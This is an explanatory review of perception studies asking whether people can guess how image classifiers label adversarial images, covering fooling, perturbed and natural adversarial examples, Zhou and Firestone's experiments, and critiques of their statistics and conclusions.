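# Do humans predict how machines classify adversarial images? Evidence from perception studies

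## What is an adversarial image, and what does it mean to predict the machine's answer?

An adversarial image is a picture made or selected so that an image classifier gives it a wrong or senseless label, usually with high confidence. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a category name, such as "bagel" or "panda". Computer scientists study these images largely as a security problem, since an altered stop sign that a driverless car misreads could cause a crash. Psychologists became interested in what the images might show about human vision. If a classifier calls a patch of coloured stripes a baseball and no person would, then the classifier and the human visual system are presumably doing different things, which is a problem for using such classifiers as models of human vision. This argument assumes that people would not choose the same label,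 and since 2019 several groups have tested that assumption by asking people to guess the machine's answer.

### A fixed list of labels

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, a type of neural network that passes small filters across a picture and combines their outputs over many layers. They learn from labelled examples, often from one of two collections. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten categories. After training, a classifier can choose only from a fixed list of answers.

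For each picture, the network computes one score per label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

A toy classifier with three labels might give an image of a round golden blob a score of 6 for "bagel", 3 for "pretzel" and 1 for "pinwheel". The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 426.2. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives roughly 95% for bagel, 5% for pretzel and 1% for pinwheel (the total is 101% because of rounding). The classifier therefore answers "bagel" with 95% confidence.

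The machine has no "none of these" option. Its probabilities add up to one for any input, so even a photograph of a bicycle would come out as some mixture of bagel, pretzel and pinwheel. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −4, −7 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A confidence of 95% therefore means only that bagel scored much higher than the other labels, and the picture may look little like a bagel.

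An obvious fix is to reject any answer whose probability is low. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that this helps a little with ordinary pictures of unlisted things but does not solve the problem of adversarial images, which get high probabilities. They proposed a replacement for softmax that can return "unknown" and that compares the whole pattern of scores with the typical pattern for the winning label. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales, whereas an image built only to raise "hammerhead" often does not. Bendale and Boult concede that their method would still miss an image pushed from one label to a similar one, such as from hammerhead to great white.

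### Fooling, perturbed and natural adversarial images

A fooling image looks like no familiar object to a person, yet a classifier labels it confidently. The best-known set comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). They generated the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes a population of images and keeps the ones that score highest. The target was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. In one version, the algorithm changed pixels independently, and the results look like television static. In the other, it changed a formula that draws the picture, which produced regular patterns with repeated shapes. AlexNet labeled one of these, red stitch-like marks on a white background, as "baseball".

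The patterned images fooled AlexNet more effectively than the static did. After 5,000 generations, its median confidence in the patterned images was about 88%, close to its confidence in real photographs. For the static, the median was about 22% after 20,000 generations. Still, AlexNet was at least 99% confident in static images for 45 of the 1,000 categories.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the network with an extra label for fooling images. On ImageNet, this lowered the network's median confidence on newly bred images from 88% to 12%. Retraining did not help with handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, the algorithm still produced unrecognizable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

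A perturbed image starts from an ordinary picture. Someone alters it so that the classifier changes its label while people still see the original object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave such inputs the name "adversarial examples" and showed a set of slightly altered photographs of different things, every one of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". In symbols,

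x' = x + d, with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where x is the original picture, d is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon), the perturbation size, is the most that any single pixel value may change. Digital pictures usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so papers often write epsilon as a fraction of 255. At 1/255 each value may move by one step, and at 8/255 by eight.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how changing each pixel value by one step can be enough, because the small effects add up. Suppose a score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 (an invented figure), and every value moves by 1/255 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score drops by about 6, enough to wipe out the bagel's lead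 in the toy example. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases it causes in the score largely cancel out. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for a quick recipe to work. The recipe is to calculate which direction of change in each pixel value increases the network's error, then move every value by epsilon in that direction. In their famous example, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon" after a change equal to the smallest step in the image's encoding, although the photograph still looked like a panda to the eye.

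The weakness persists in networks developed since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial perturbation as a small, well-crafted change to a natural input that can leave the original and altered images looking identical.

Some perturbations are easier to see. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, limited how many pixels they changed but not how much each one changed. On average they switched 32 of a digit's 784 pixels to full brightness, which leaves visible speckles. The speckles give a person something to go on when guessing the machine's answer, while the panda's perturbation may be invisible. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, pointed out that some perturbations of that kind are too small to alter any pixel as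 a monitor displays it, and they doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda image.

Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people find easy to classify, chosen because classifiers get them wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet categories, removed those that ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classified correctly, and hand-picked 7,500 clear examples from the rest. A different network, DenseNet-121, got about 2% of them right, whereas the graduate students who helped build the set got an estimated 90% right. Classifiers labelled several photographs of a swimming alligator as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

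Hendrycks and colleagues made a companion set of 2,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories, again keeping those that the classifier labeled confidently. The classifier cannot label these photographs correctly because it must choose from the 1,000 categories.

### The claim that people cannot read these images

Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". They wrote that people might make out features of the target in the static images once told the label, but would not recognize it unprompted, and they took the same view of the patterned images. They based these claims on their own inspection of the images and reported no experiment with human observers.

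Their paper also contains reasons for doubt. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and a few images, such as the chain-link fence, resemble their category outright. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation was that the algorithm only needs to produce features that separate one category from the other 999, and such features can be quite visible without forming an object. The phrase about human eyes therefore covers two claims. The first, that people would not name the object if they saw the image without a label, is plausible for most of the set. The second, that people could not connect the image with the label even when given it, is much stronger, and the paper's own examples are evidence against it.

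As Zhou and Firestone observed, researchers often asserted that humans and machines classify adversarial images differently, but seldom checked. For perturbed images, this assumption is partly built into the definition, since an image hardly counts as adversarial if people give it the same wrong label as the machine.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An experimenter who shows someone an adversarial image can ask at least four things:

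- Which label did the machine give this image?
- What would you call this image?
- Will the machine be wrong here?
- Has someone tampered with this image?

A participant's prediction of the machine's label is correct if it matches the machine's actual output. Zhou and Firestone call this a "machine-theory-of-mind" task. They told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to work out which answer it had given. The question "What would you call this image?" has a different standard of correctness because it asks for the participant's own judgement, which the experimenter can afterwards compare with the machine's.

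Whether the machine will be wrong is a yes-or-no question, and a person can answer it correctly without any idea of what the wrong label will be. *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) tested people on this question with natural adversarial images. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that human oversight of a classifier depends on answering it, and that people tend to assume the machine's decision process mirrors their own. This tendency, called belief projection, amounts to predicting the machine's label by asking "what would I call it?" That strategy always fails on a successfully perturbed image if the person still sees the original object, but it could well succeed on a fooling image if the person and the network respond to the same orange and blue.

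The tampering question is whether a picture has been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) studies training for robustness, which means training on perturbed images so that small changes no longer flip the label. It also reports an experiment in which 330 people each saw 50 images and judged whether each one was perturbed. Each set mixed untouched images with versions perturbed at epsilons of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants did not have to name an object or guess a label.

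Confusing these questions leads to bad inferences. Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people online and asked whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. With up to about 14% of the pixels altered, participants still named the original digit 90% of the time, compared with 95% for unaltered digits. They concluded from this that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". But they never asked participants about the perturbation, and a person can see altered pixels and still recognize the original digit.

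*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets three separate conditions for an adversarial image when the attack has no limit on pixel changes, as when it recolours a wall. The label that people most often give must stay the same, the model's label must differ from it, and people's ratings of how modified the picture looks must stay within a set tolerance of their ratings for untouched pictures. In tests with 346 participants, six published attacks all failed the third condition, so a picture can evidently look modified even when people still give it the same label.

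### Forced choice and chance level

Almost all experiments on guessing the machine's label use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Typically they see an image with the machine's label and one or more foil labels, which are wrong answers the experimenter has added. Sometimes they instead see one label and choose among several images. For perturbed digits, the experimenters have to exclude the original digit because nearly everyone would otherwise pick it, which leaves nine options.

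Forced choice puts participants in a position similar to the network's. Zhou and Firestone stress that the network also has to pick the best of the labels it has, rather than describe the image freely. With forced choice, some answers will match the network's by luck. Chance level, the rate of agreement that random answers would produce, is one divided by the number of options: 50% with two, 25% with four, 12.5% with eight and about 2.1% with 48.

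Raw percentages from different tasks are therefore not comparable. A participant who can match one image in five to the machine's label and guesses blindly on the rest would agree with the machine 60% of the time with two options, but about 22% of the time with 48.

The choice of foils matters as much as their number. If the image is a golden blob, colour alone is enough to pick "bagel" over "pinwheel", but not over "pretzel". In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) distinguish between random foils and competitive labels, which they chose because they share visible features with the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the competitive labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" over all 999 other ImageNet labels, whereas a participant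 who chose "volcano" picked it over only the few others on the screen.

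## Can people pick the label a machine gave to an adversarial image?

When people choose from a short list of labels, they pick the machine's label more often than chance, at least for images with features or alterations they can see. The main evidence comes from eight experiments by Zhou and Firestone, with 1,800 people and five published sets of adversarial images. Participants scored above chance in all eight, although what they had to do to score above chance varied a good deal between experiments.

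### The machine-theory-of-mind task

Zhou and Firestone recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment had a separate group of 200 people, except the last, which had 400. The researchers told participants that a machine had given a surprising answer for every picture in the set, and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess that answer. In most experiments, participants saw each image once, in random order, and clicked a button to answer. The next picture appeared half a second later, without feedback on the guess.

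Zhou and Firestone excluded participants who quit early, submitted incomplete data, or had a median response time under one second, since the fast responders had probably clicked through without looking. That left 1,595 of the 1,800 participants, and the results stayed statistically reliable when they included everyone.

For the first experiment, they report mean agreement, the average share of images on which a participant picked the machine's label. For all eight experiments, they report the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance, and the share of images on which participants as a group did so. They chose these two figures because raw accuracy also depends on attention, motivation and time spent looking. But with two options and 48 images, someone who matched the machine on 25 images counts as above chance, and so does someone who matched it on all 48. The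 percentages below therefore show how common above-chance agreement was, but not how strong it was. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated mean agreement from the same data and found that it ranged from about 10% with 48 labels to 74% with two.

| Experiment | Images | Network fooled | Options | People analysed | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned images | AlexNet | Machine's label or a random label | 185 | 98% | 94% |
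| 2 | Same 48 | AlexNet | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | Same 48 | AlexNet | All 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | Same 48, with the question "What is this?" | AlexNet | All 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 8 static images | AlexNet | All 8 images, for a given label | 167 | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | LeNet | Nine digits | 164 | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noise patch | Inception v3 | Machine's label or a random label | 195 | 87% | 100% |
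| 7 | 106 altered 3D objects | Inception v3 | Machine's label or a random label | 368 | 83% | 78% |

LeNet is a small digit-reading network from 1998. Inception v3 is an ImageNet network from 2015, more accurate than AlexNet.

### Patterned images, with two labels and with 48

The first four experiments used the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet. In Experiment 1, participants saw an image above two labels, the machine's label for it and one from another of the 48 images. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images. This is strong evidence against the claim that people could not match such images to their labels even when shown the labels.

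Colour alone might explain that result, since people could choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. For Experiment 2, Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". Most participants still picked AlexNet's first choice more often than chance, but the number of images on which the group agreed with the machine fell from 45 to 34. Zhou and Firestone took this fall as a sign of overlap, because if people find the network's second choice more tempting than a random label, their ranking of the labels resembles the network's to some extent. The experiment rules out colour matching as a full explanation only to the extent that the first and second choices name objects of the same colour, as "bagel" and "pretzel" do.

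With two labels to choose from, people can also succeed by elimination. A participant who is sure that the blob is not a pinwheel will choose correctly whether or not it looks like a bagel. In Experiment 3a, all 48 labels were on the screen at once, so ruling out one or two helped little. The share of participants above chance dropped only to 88%. Zhou and Firestone also pooled the answers and ranked the labels by popularity for each image. The machine's label was among the five most popular for 63% of the images, against 10.4% by chance. The 63% comes from the pooled answers of 161 people, and individual participants could have been right much less often.

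In Experiment 3b, participants saw each image with the words "What is this?" and chose the label they would give it themselves from the same 48 options. They heard nothing about guessing a machine's answer. The results were almost the same as in 3a, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that the agreement did not depend on how unusual the guessing task was.

The match between 3a and 3b can be read another way. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that reworks the published data, points out that participants in both experiments may simply have been saying what the images looked like to them. If so, the instruction to think like a machine had very little effect, and people agreed with AlexNet by belief projection, because some of the same colours and shapes suggested the same label to both. The agreement would still be real, but it would be evidence about visible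 features in the images and little evidence of any insight people have into machines. The design of 3a and 3b does not separate the two readings. Newer work often asks for people's own judgement outright. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, 60 people each chose between two labels for 168 images made with more recent models.

Zhou and Firestone thought their choice of images made the test hard, because the people who created the images were trying to fool a network and did not consider human vision. The blog post disputes this for the patterned images, stating that visitors to a website called PicBreeder bred them by picking the ones they liked, which would have favoured pictures that look like something. This misreads Nguyen and colleagues, who showed a handful of PicBreeder images to demonstrate that their drawing method could produce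 recognizable pictures. AlexNet's score alone determined which fooling images survived from one generation to the next.

### Static images and the effect of practice

The static images have no parts as obvious as the red stitch marks in the patterned "baseball" image. In Experiment 4, Zhou and Firestone used eight static images, with labels such as "robin" and "centipede", and reversed the task. All eight images stayed on the screen throughout. On each trial, one label appeared beside five ordinary photographs of the thing it named, and the participant picked the static image that matched it best.

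Random guessing would match the machine's label one time in eight. Participants beat that rate on all eight images, and on six of them their most frequent choice was also the machine's. So agreement does not require a pattern as obvious as red stitching. It may still require some visible structure, because Zhou and Firestone mention that each static image contains a small object, often near the centre, that is visible on very close inspection. The photographs may also have helped, since they let participants compare colours and outlines without having to remember what a centipede looks like.

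Participants' accuracy also rose over the eight trials (r = 0.79 between accuracy and trial number) and was reliably higher on the last trial than on the first. Zhou and Firestone suggested that familiarity with such images might help people anticipate a machine's answers, and that training might help further.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* suggests that participants may have improved over the trials by elimination rather than learning. The same eight images appeared on every trial and each had one correct label, so a participant who had already used an image for "robin" could rule it out for "centipede". In that analysis, the fitted accuracy rises from about 23% on the first trial to about 35% on the eighth. Elimination could well account for the rise, but not for the first-trial accuracy, which is already nearly twice the chance level of 12.5%. Elimination also doesn't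 help people who guess blindly, because someone who randomly assigns each image to a different label still has a one in eight chance of being right on every trial. It only helps people who have already matched some images correctly. The practice effect is therefore weak evidence of learning, though it is consistent with participants having had some real information from the start.

A proper test of learning needs feedback and then new images. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, had already run one with ordinary photographs, and Zhou and Firestone cite it as a related task. The machine was a network that answers typed questions about a picture, such as "What color is the umbrella?", from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. It was right about 62% of the time. Its quirks included sometimes naming the main colour of the whole scene when asked the colour of a small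 object, and giving a colour for the grass in a picture without any grass. Participants had to guess its exact answer from the same list of 1,000.

People who had never seen the network answer questions matched its answer 25% of the time, whereas always guessing "yes", its most common answer, would have matched 16% of the time. In a second study, each participant guessed the network's answers to a single question about 100 photographs. Some saw the network's real answer after each of their first 50 guesses, but no one received feedback on the last 50. On those last 50, people who had received feedback earlier matched the network 51% of the time and the others 21%. Always guessing the network's most common answer to the question would have matched 31% of the time, so the group that received feedback had learned more than which answer was common.

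Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had people predict whether the network would be right, without saying what its answer would be. At first people expected a correct answer in 75% of cases, but the network was right in only 62%. Feedback raised the accuracy of these predictions from about 63% to 76% in the second study. Showing participants the network's confidence, or a map of the image regions that influenced its answer, brought no significant gain beyond feedback. The comparison with and without feedback involved only 28 people across both tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase from 21% to 51% is large. The images were ordinary photographs, some paired with irrelevant questions, and none had been altered to fool the network.

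### Altered digits, photographs and objects

Unlike fooling images, perturbed images have an obvious identity, which people may choose over the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone therefore left the true label out of the permitted answers in Experiments 5 to 7. For example, someone looking at a photograph of a daisy with a strange patch in the corner might have to choose between "jaguar" and "milk can".

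Experiment 5 used Papernot and colleagues' digits, whose speckles made LeNet misclassify them, for example labeling a 4 as a 7. Participants looked at ten clean digits on the screen and picked the one, other than the original, that they thought the machine had labeled the speckled digit as. Zhou and Firestone report 100 altered digits, but each grid Papernot and colleagues published contains 90 altered digits and the ten originals, so the count may include ten unaltered digits.

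Most participants were above chance, perhaps partly because the speckles on an altered 4 can contain some of the new digit's shape, at least for some digits. Papernot and colleagues also ran their method on a blank image, so that the result contained only the pixels that push LeNet towards a given digit. The digit was clearly recognizable for 0, 2, 3 and 5.

However, the blog post's reanalysis found that participants answered "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever the machine's label was. An 8 has loops and strokes in most of the places where other digits have them, so extra speckles may suggest an 8 regardless of LeNet's label. This bias alone would not raise agreement above chance, since always answering "8" would match the machine about one time in nine, the same as guessing. It does mean that for most of the machine's labels, the most common human answer was a different digit.

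Digits are small and simple, the alterations could cover up to 14% of the pixels, and many of the speckles sat on top of the digit. Experiment 6 avoided these limitations by using photographs from *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018). Karmon and colleagues confined the alteration to a square of 42 by 42 pixels in a picture of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, and kept it away from the main object. To make a patch that works on many photographs, they repeatedly pasted it at a random place in a random picture and adjusted its pixels to raise the score of the target label and lower that of the original. Inception v3 labelled a subway train "milk can" when the photograph had such a patch in the corner.

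Zhou and Firestone chose 22 of these photographs, all with a confidence above 75% for the wrong label. Participants saw the machine's label and a random one from the same set, each with five example photographs. They favoured the machine's label for all 22 images. Karmon and colleagues had noticed that many of their patches contain fur, eyes or the general shape of the target and look like a miniature version of it, which makes this result less surprising. A person who spots a tiny fish in the corner can choose the fish label without much idea of how machines classify images. The experiment also shows that people can make sense of a very small alteration, well away from the object, without knowing how it was made.

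In all of these experiments the attack worked on a flat picture, and many such attacks fail when someone rotates, resizes or blurs the picture. Experiment 7 used objects from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues recoloured the surfaces of computer models of objects such as a turtle, an orange and a sofa. They searched for a surface that would make Inception v3 give a chosen wrong label on average over many random viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. With ten objects and 20 random target labels for each, the network gave the target label in 83% of the random poses. They also 3D-printed a turtle, which the network labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

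From this collection, Zhou and Firestone took 106 objects that the network had mislabelled with over 95% confidence from at least three viewpoints. They showed the three most confident views together, again with two labels and example photographs. An orange that the network labelled "power drill", for example, might appear with "power drill" and another object's false label. Participants were above chance for 78% of the objects, the lowest figure among the three experiments that paired the machine's label with a random one. Athalye and colleagues drew the target labels at random, so some were close to the truth. One example in the blog post is a dog with the target "airedale", a breed of dog. Participants can agree with the machine about such an object just by recognizing it.

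Because the true label was missing, none of these three experiments tests whether anyone would mistake a turtle for a rifle. Zhou and Firestone say so for the digits, describing the question as which digit people would have picked if they couldn't give their first impression. According to the blog post, participants who know that the machine went wrong will look for whatever could have misled it, so their success shows that people can work out the cause of an error, which is different from processing images as the machine does. Zhou and Firestone defend the format on practical grounds, arguing that a driver who sees odd marks on a speed limit sign and suspects tampering also has only a few possible readings to consider.

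### Modest and strong conclusions

Zhou and Firestone did not expect people to decipher every adversarial image. They thought that, even in a forced choice, people would probably not pick "gibbon" for the panda image that a machine labels a gibbon. They gave two reasons why images with such faint alterations matter less to the comparison between people and machines. First, the alterations are fragile. A small rotation or change of size usually restores the correct label, so they would not work well against a camera on a moving car. Second, people may miss the alterations because of the limits of the eye's sharpness and contrast sensitivity, not because of how they categorize objects. Zhou and Firestone also conjectured that robust attacks with visible noise will tend to produce images that people can decipher. Both reasons have some force, but they also narrow the result, because they exclude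 the kind of adversarial image that people are least likely to decipher.

Zhou and Firestone also concede that participants probably did not recognize most of the images in the ordinary sense, and would have had trouble naming the targets without the labels in front of them. They concede too that nobody could tell beforehand which images people would match to the machine's label. In Experiment 1, participants preferred a random label to the machine's for three of the 48 images, and Zhou and Firestone say these three come closest to what an adversarial image is supposed to be. They suggest that developers may always need to test candidate images on people to find such cases.

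The conclusion in the discussion section is fairly careful. The results imply "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the image features that people and machines use, or can use, to label an image. People's intuition about such images can be "a meaningful source of information" about the machine's answer, though there may be other reasons to doubt that human and machine vision are alike.

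Other parts of the paper make stronger claims. The title says that humans can decipher adversarial images. The abstract calls human and machine classification "robustly related" and adds that human intuition "may be a surprisingly reliable guide" to what machines get right and wrong. Zhou and Firestone write that Experiment 1 suggests "surprisingly universal agreement". The version they submitted in December 2018 was worded even more strongly, saying that intuition "is thus" a surprisingly reliable guide, and a "far more reliable" one than people had imagined. Before publication, they changed "is thus" to "may be" and dropped "far".

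The careful conclusion requires only that people agree with the machine at a rate dependably above chance, and a participant who matches it on a handful of 48 images contributes to that. To be a reliable guide to the machine's labels, people's choices would have to match them most of the time.

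## How much agreement is there, and how should it be measured?

When participants chose from 48 labels, they matched AlexNet's label on an average of about five of the 48 images, or 10%. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants in the same experiment chose the machine's label at above-chance rates. Both figures are correct and come from the same answers, but the first measures how often participants agreed with the machine, and the second measures how many of them agreed more often than chance.

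Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, objected that the 88% sounds more impressive than it is. Chance is one match in 48, so two matches were enough to put a participant among the 88%. The count of images has the same weakness. They put chance at about four people in 200, so an image counted as agreed once five people had picked the machine's label. (After exclusions only 161 people remained, and four were enough.)

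### What a blindfolded participant would score

In their fuller 2020 paper, Dujmović and colleagues calculated how people would score if they wore blindfolds and picked one of the 48 labels at random each time. The chance of matching the machine on exactly *k* of the 48 images follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = [48! / (k! (48 − k)!)] × (1/48)^k × (47/48)^(48 − k)

This gives a 36.4% chance of no matches, 37.2% of exactly one, and 26.4% of two or more. One match is what chance predicts, and Zhou and Firestone counted half of the people with one match as agreeing with the machine. If participants guessed at random, about 45% of them would therefore be counted as agreeing (26.4% plus half of 37.2%).

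The same formula shows that a slight ability to match the machine would raise the share of participants above chance from 45% to 88%, although neither group published this second calculation. If everyone had a one in 16 chance of matching the machine on each image, or three matches in 48 on average, 88% would count as above chance. The real average was 4.9 matches. Had all participants been equally good, that average would have put about 98% above chance, so some must have done little better than guess. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half the images.

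### Mean agreement in the eight experiments

The means below come from Dujmović and colleagues. The last two columns are a new calculation from those means.

| Experiment | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level | Corrected for guessing | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: patterned images, random foil | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% | 1.5 |
| 2: patterned images, machine's second choice as foil | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% | 1.2 |
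| 3a: patterned images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% | 4.9 |
| 3b: the same, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% | 4.8 |
| 4: static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% | 2.3 |
| 5: altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% | 6% | 1.4 |
| 6: photographs with a patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% | 1.5 |
| 7: altered 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% | 1.2 |

Dujmović and colleagues, the source of these means, list nine images for the digits and ten for the photographs with a patch, but the original paper reports 100 and 22. The percentages may still be right. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, the blog post that reanalyzed the same data, found overall agreement of 60.6% in Experiment 2 and 58.9% in Experiment 7, within about a point of Dujmović and colleagues' figures. It gives no overall figure for the digits or the patches.

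The share of people above chance is similar across the experiments in the table, but mean agreement varies widely. The share can even rank experiments in the wrong order. More people were above chance on the digits (89%) than on the static images (81%), yet participants averaged only five percentage points above chance on the digits and more than 16 points above it on the static images. This is probably because each person judged 100 digits but only eight static images, and over 100 trials even a small advantage will usually put someone above chance.

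The correction for guessing assumes that a participant knows the machine's answer for some fraction of the images and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. That fraction is

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

Agreement can be measured as the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that participants achieved. This is (0.742 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 48%, for Experiment 1, which used two labels, and 8% for Experiment 3a, which used 48. By this measure, agreement was six times as strong in Experiment 1. Dividing the agreement rate by chance reverses the order, because participants matched the machine 1.5 times as often as they would have by guessing in Experiment 1 and 4.9 times as often in Experiment 3a.

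The two experiments used the same 48 images and the same network. If participants either knew an answer or guessed blindly, agreement corrected for guessing should have been about the same in both, but it fell from 48% to 8%. Participants probably had partial knowledge, which helps much more with two options than with 48. Suppose someone can narrow the 48 labels to six for 54% of the images, always keeping the machine's label, and has no idea about the rest. That person would match the machine 74% of the time with two labels and 10% with 48, as the real participants did. This is only an illustration, since two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results, but it shows that the 74% and the 10% needn't conflict.

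Distinguishing these measures also helps with a disagreement about which experiment deserves the most attention. In eLife's published peer review of Dujmović and colleagues' 2020 paper, Firestone, a reviewer, called the 48-label task a strange focus. Zhou and Firestone had designed it to be taxing, and people often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read every label. Dujmović and colleagues replied that they had picked it because its results were the most impressive and its conditions were closest to the network's own. Its result is the most impressive as a ratio to chance, but close to the weakest after correcting for guessing. The ratio is the better measure of whether people and the network pick up any of the same information. The uncorrected 10% agreement matters most for predicting the network's answer, because a prediction based on a person's choice would be wrong nine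 times out of ten.

### Agreement image by image

Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement varied widely between images, so the 10% average does not mean that people did slightly better than chance on every image. Agreement was high on the chain-link fence and the few other images that plainly depict their label. It was lower, but still better than chance, on images with some feature of the labelled object, such as the repeating rectangles of the "computer keyboard". By their count, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

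Firestone's review questioned that last number, because 39 of the 48 images in one of these experiments were above chance and only nine were below. The counts seem to differ because one of them required statistical significance. About 27 images were significantly above chance, so the 21 evidently include a dozen that were above chance but not significantly so. Firestone also objected to the statement that a "subset" of images drove the agreement, since 27 out of 48 is a majority, and 41 images were significant in Experiment 1. The reply was that 27 out of 48 is a subset, which is true, but readers are unlikely to guess that the word meant more than half.

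A better measure is where the machine's label ranked among the 48 labels when they were ordered by how many people chose them for each image. On average it ranked 9th in Experiment 3a and 10th in Experiment 3b. A random ordering would put it between 24th and 25th, so people clearly favoured it, but they usually favoured several other labels more. It was the most popular choice for 12 images in Experiment 3a and 10 in Experiment 3b, compared with about one in each by chance. For most images, people's answers were spread fairly evenly over many labels.

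Dujmović and colleagues concluded that participants were making educated guesses from colour, curvature and other features that fit several categories. The rankings support this conclusion. They are also consistent with Zhou and Firestone's top-five result, because a label can often rank in the top five without often ranking first.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* argues that agreement on the images people matched best, the chain-link fence, the spotlight and the monarch butterfly, is unremarkable because those pictures look like the things the classifier named. If so, such images should not count as evidence about adversarial images, and removing them would lower the average agreement further.

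### Counting only results that luck cannot explain

The blog post's main criticism was that the threshold included every score above chance, however slight the margin. The post instead calculated a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true rate of agreement) for each person and each image, and counted only those whose whole interval lay above chance.

| Experiment | People above chance, original count | People above chance, stricter count | Images above chance, original count | Images above chance, stricter count |
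|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 81.2% | 94% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 91% | 31.3% | 71% | 54.2% |
| 3a | 88% | 47.4% | 79% | 60.4% |
| 4 | 81% | 8.4% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 89% | 15.1% | 73% | not stated |
| 7 | 83% | 16.3% | 78% | 44.3% |

Some of these falls are large, but they overstate how much participants' answers changed. With two labels and 48 images, a person needs 32 matches to pass the stricter test. The average was 35.6 matches in Experiment 1 and 29.6 in Experiment 2. Because both averages were close to the threshold, a drop of six matches cut the share of people who passed from 81% to 31%.

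The 8.4% for the static images is the least informative figure. The post describes its intervals as 95% intervals, but its code uses stricter 99% intervals for Experiments 4 to 7. With only eight trials, a participant had to match at least five images to pass, and someone guessing at random and independently on each trial would do that about once in 800 attempts. The 8.4% is better read as a sign that eight trials are too few to establish much about any one person, although the post calls it "exceptionally troubling" for the original interpretation.

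The post also kept most of the people whom Zhou and Firestone had excluded for answering too fast, which probably lowered its figures. In an earlier draft, Dujmović and colleagues ran a similar test on each participant's results and found that 57.8% of participants in Experiment 3a were significantly above chance, compared with 47.4% in the post.

### Firestone's review and the reply

The draft presented the change from 88% to 57.8% as a drop. In the review, Firestone pointed out that the two percentages have different baselines. Random guessers would score 45% on the first measure but at most 5% on the second, because no more than one guesser in 20 would pass a significance test at the usual level. Against those baselines, 57.8% is if anything the more impressive result. Firestone was right, and the same point applies to the blog post's table. Dujmović and colleagues deleted the passage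 and the table that went with it.

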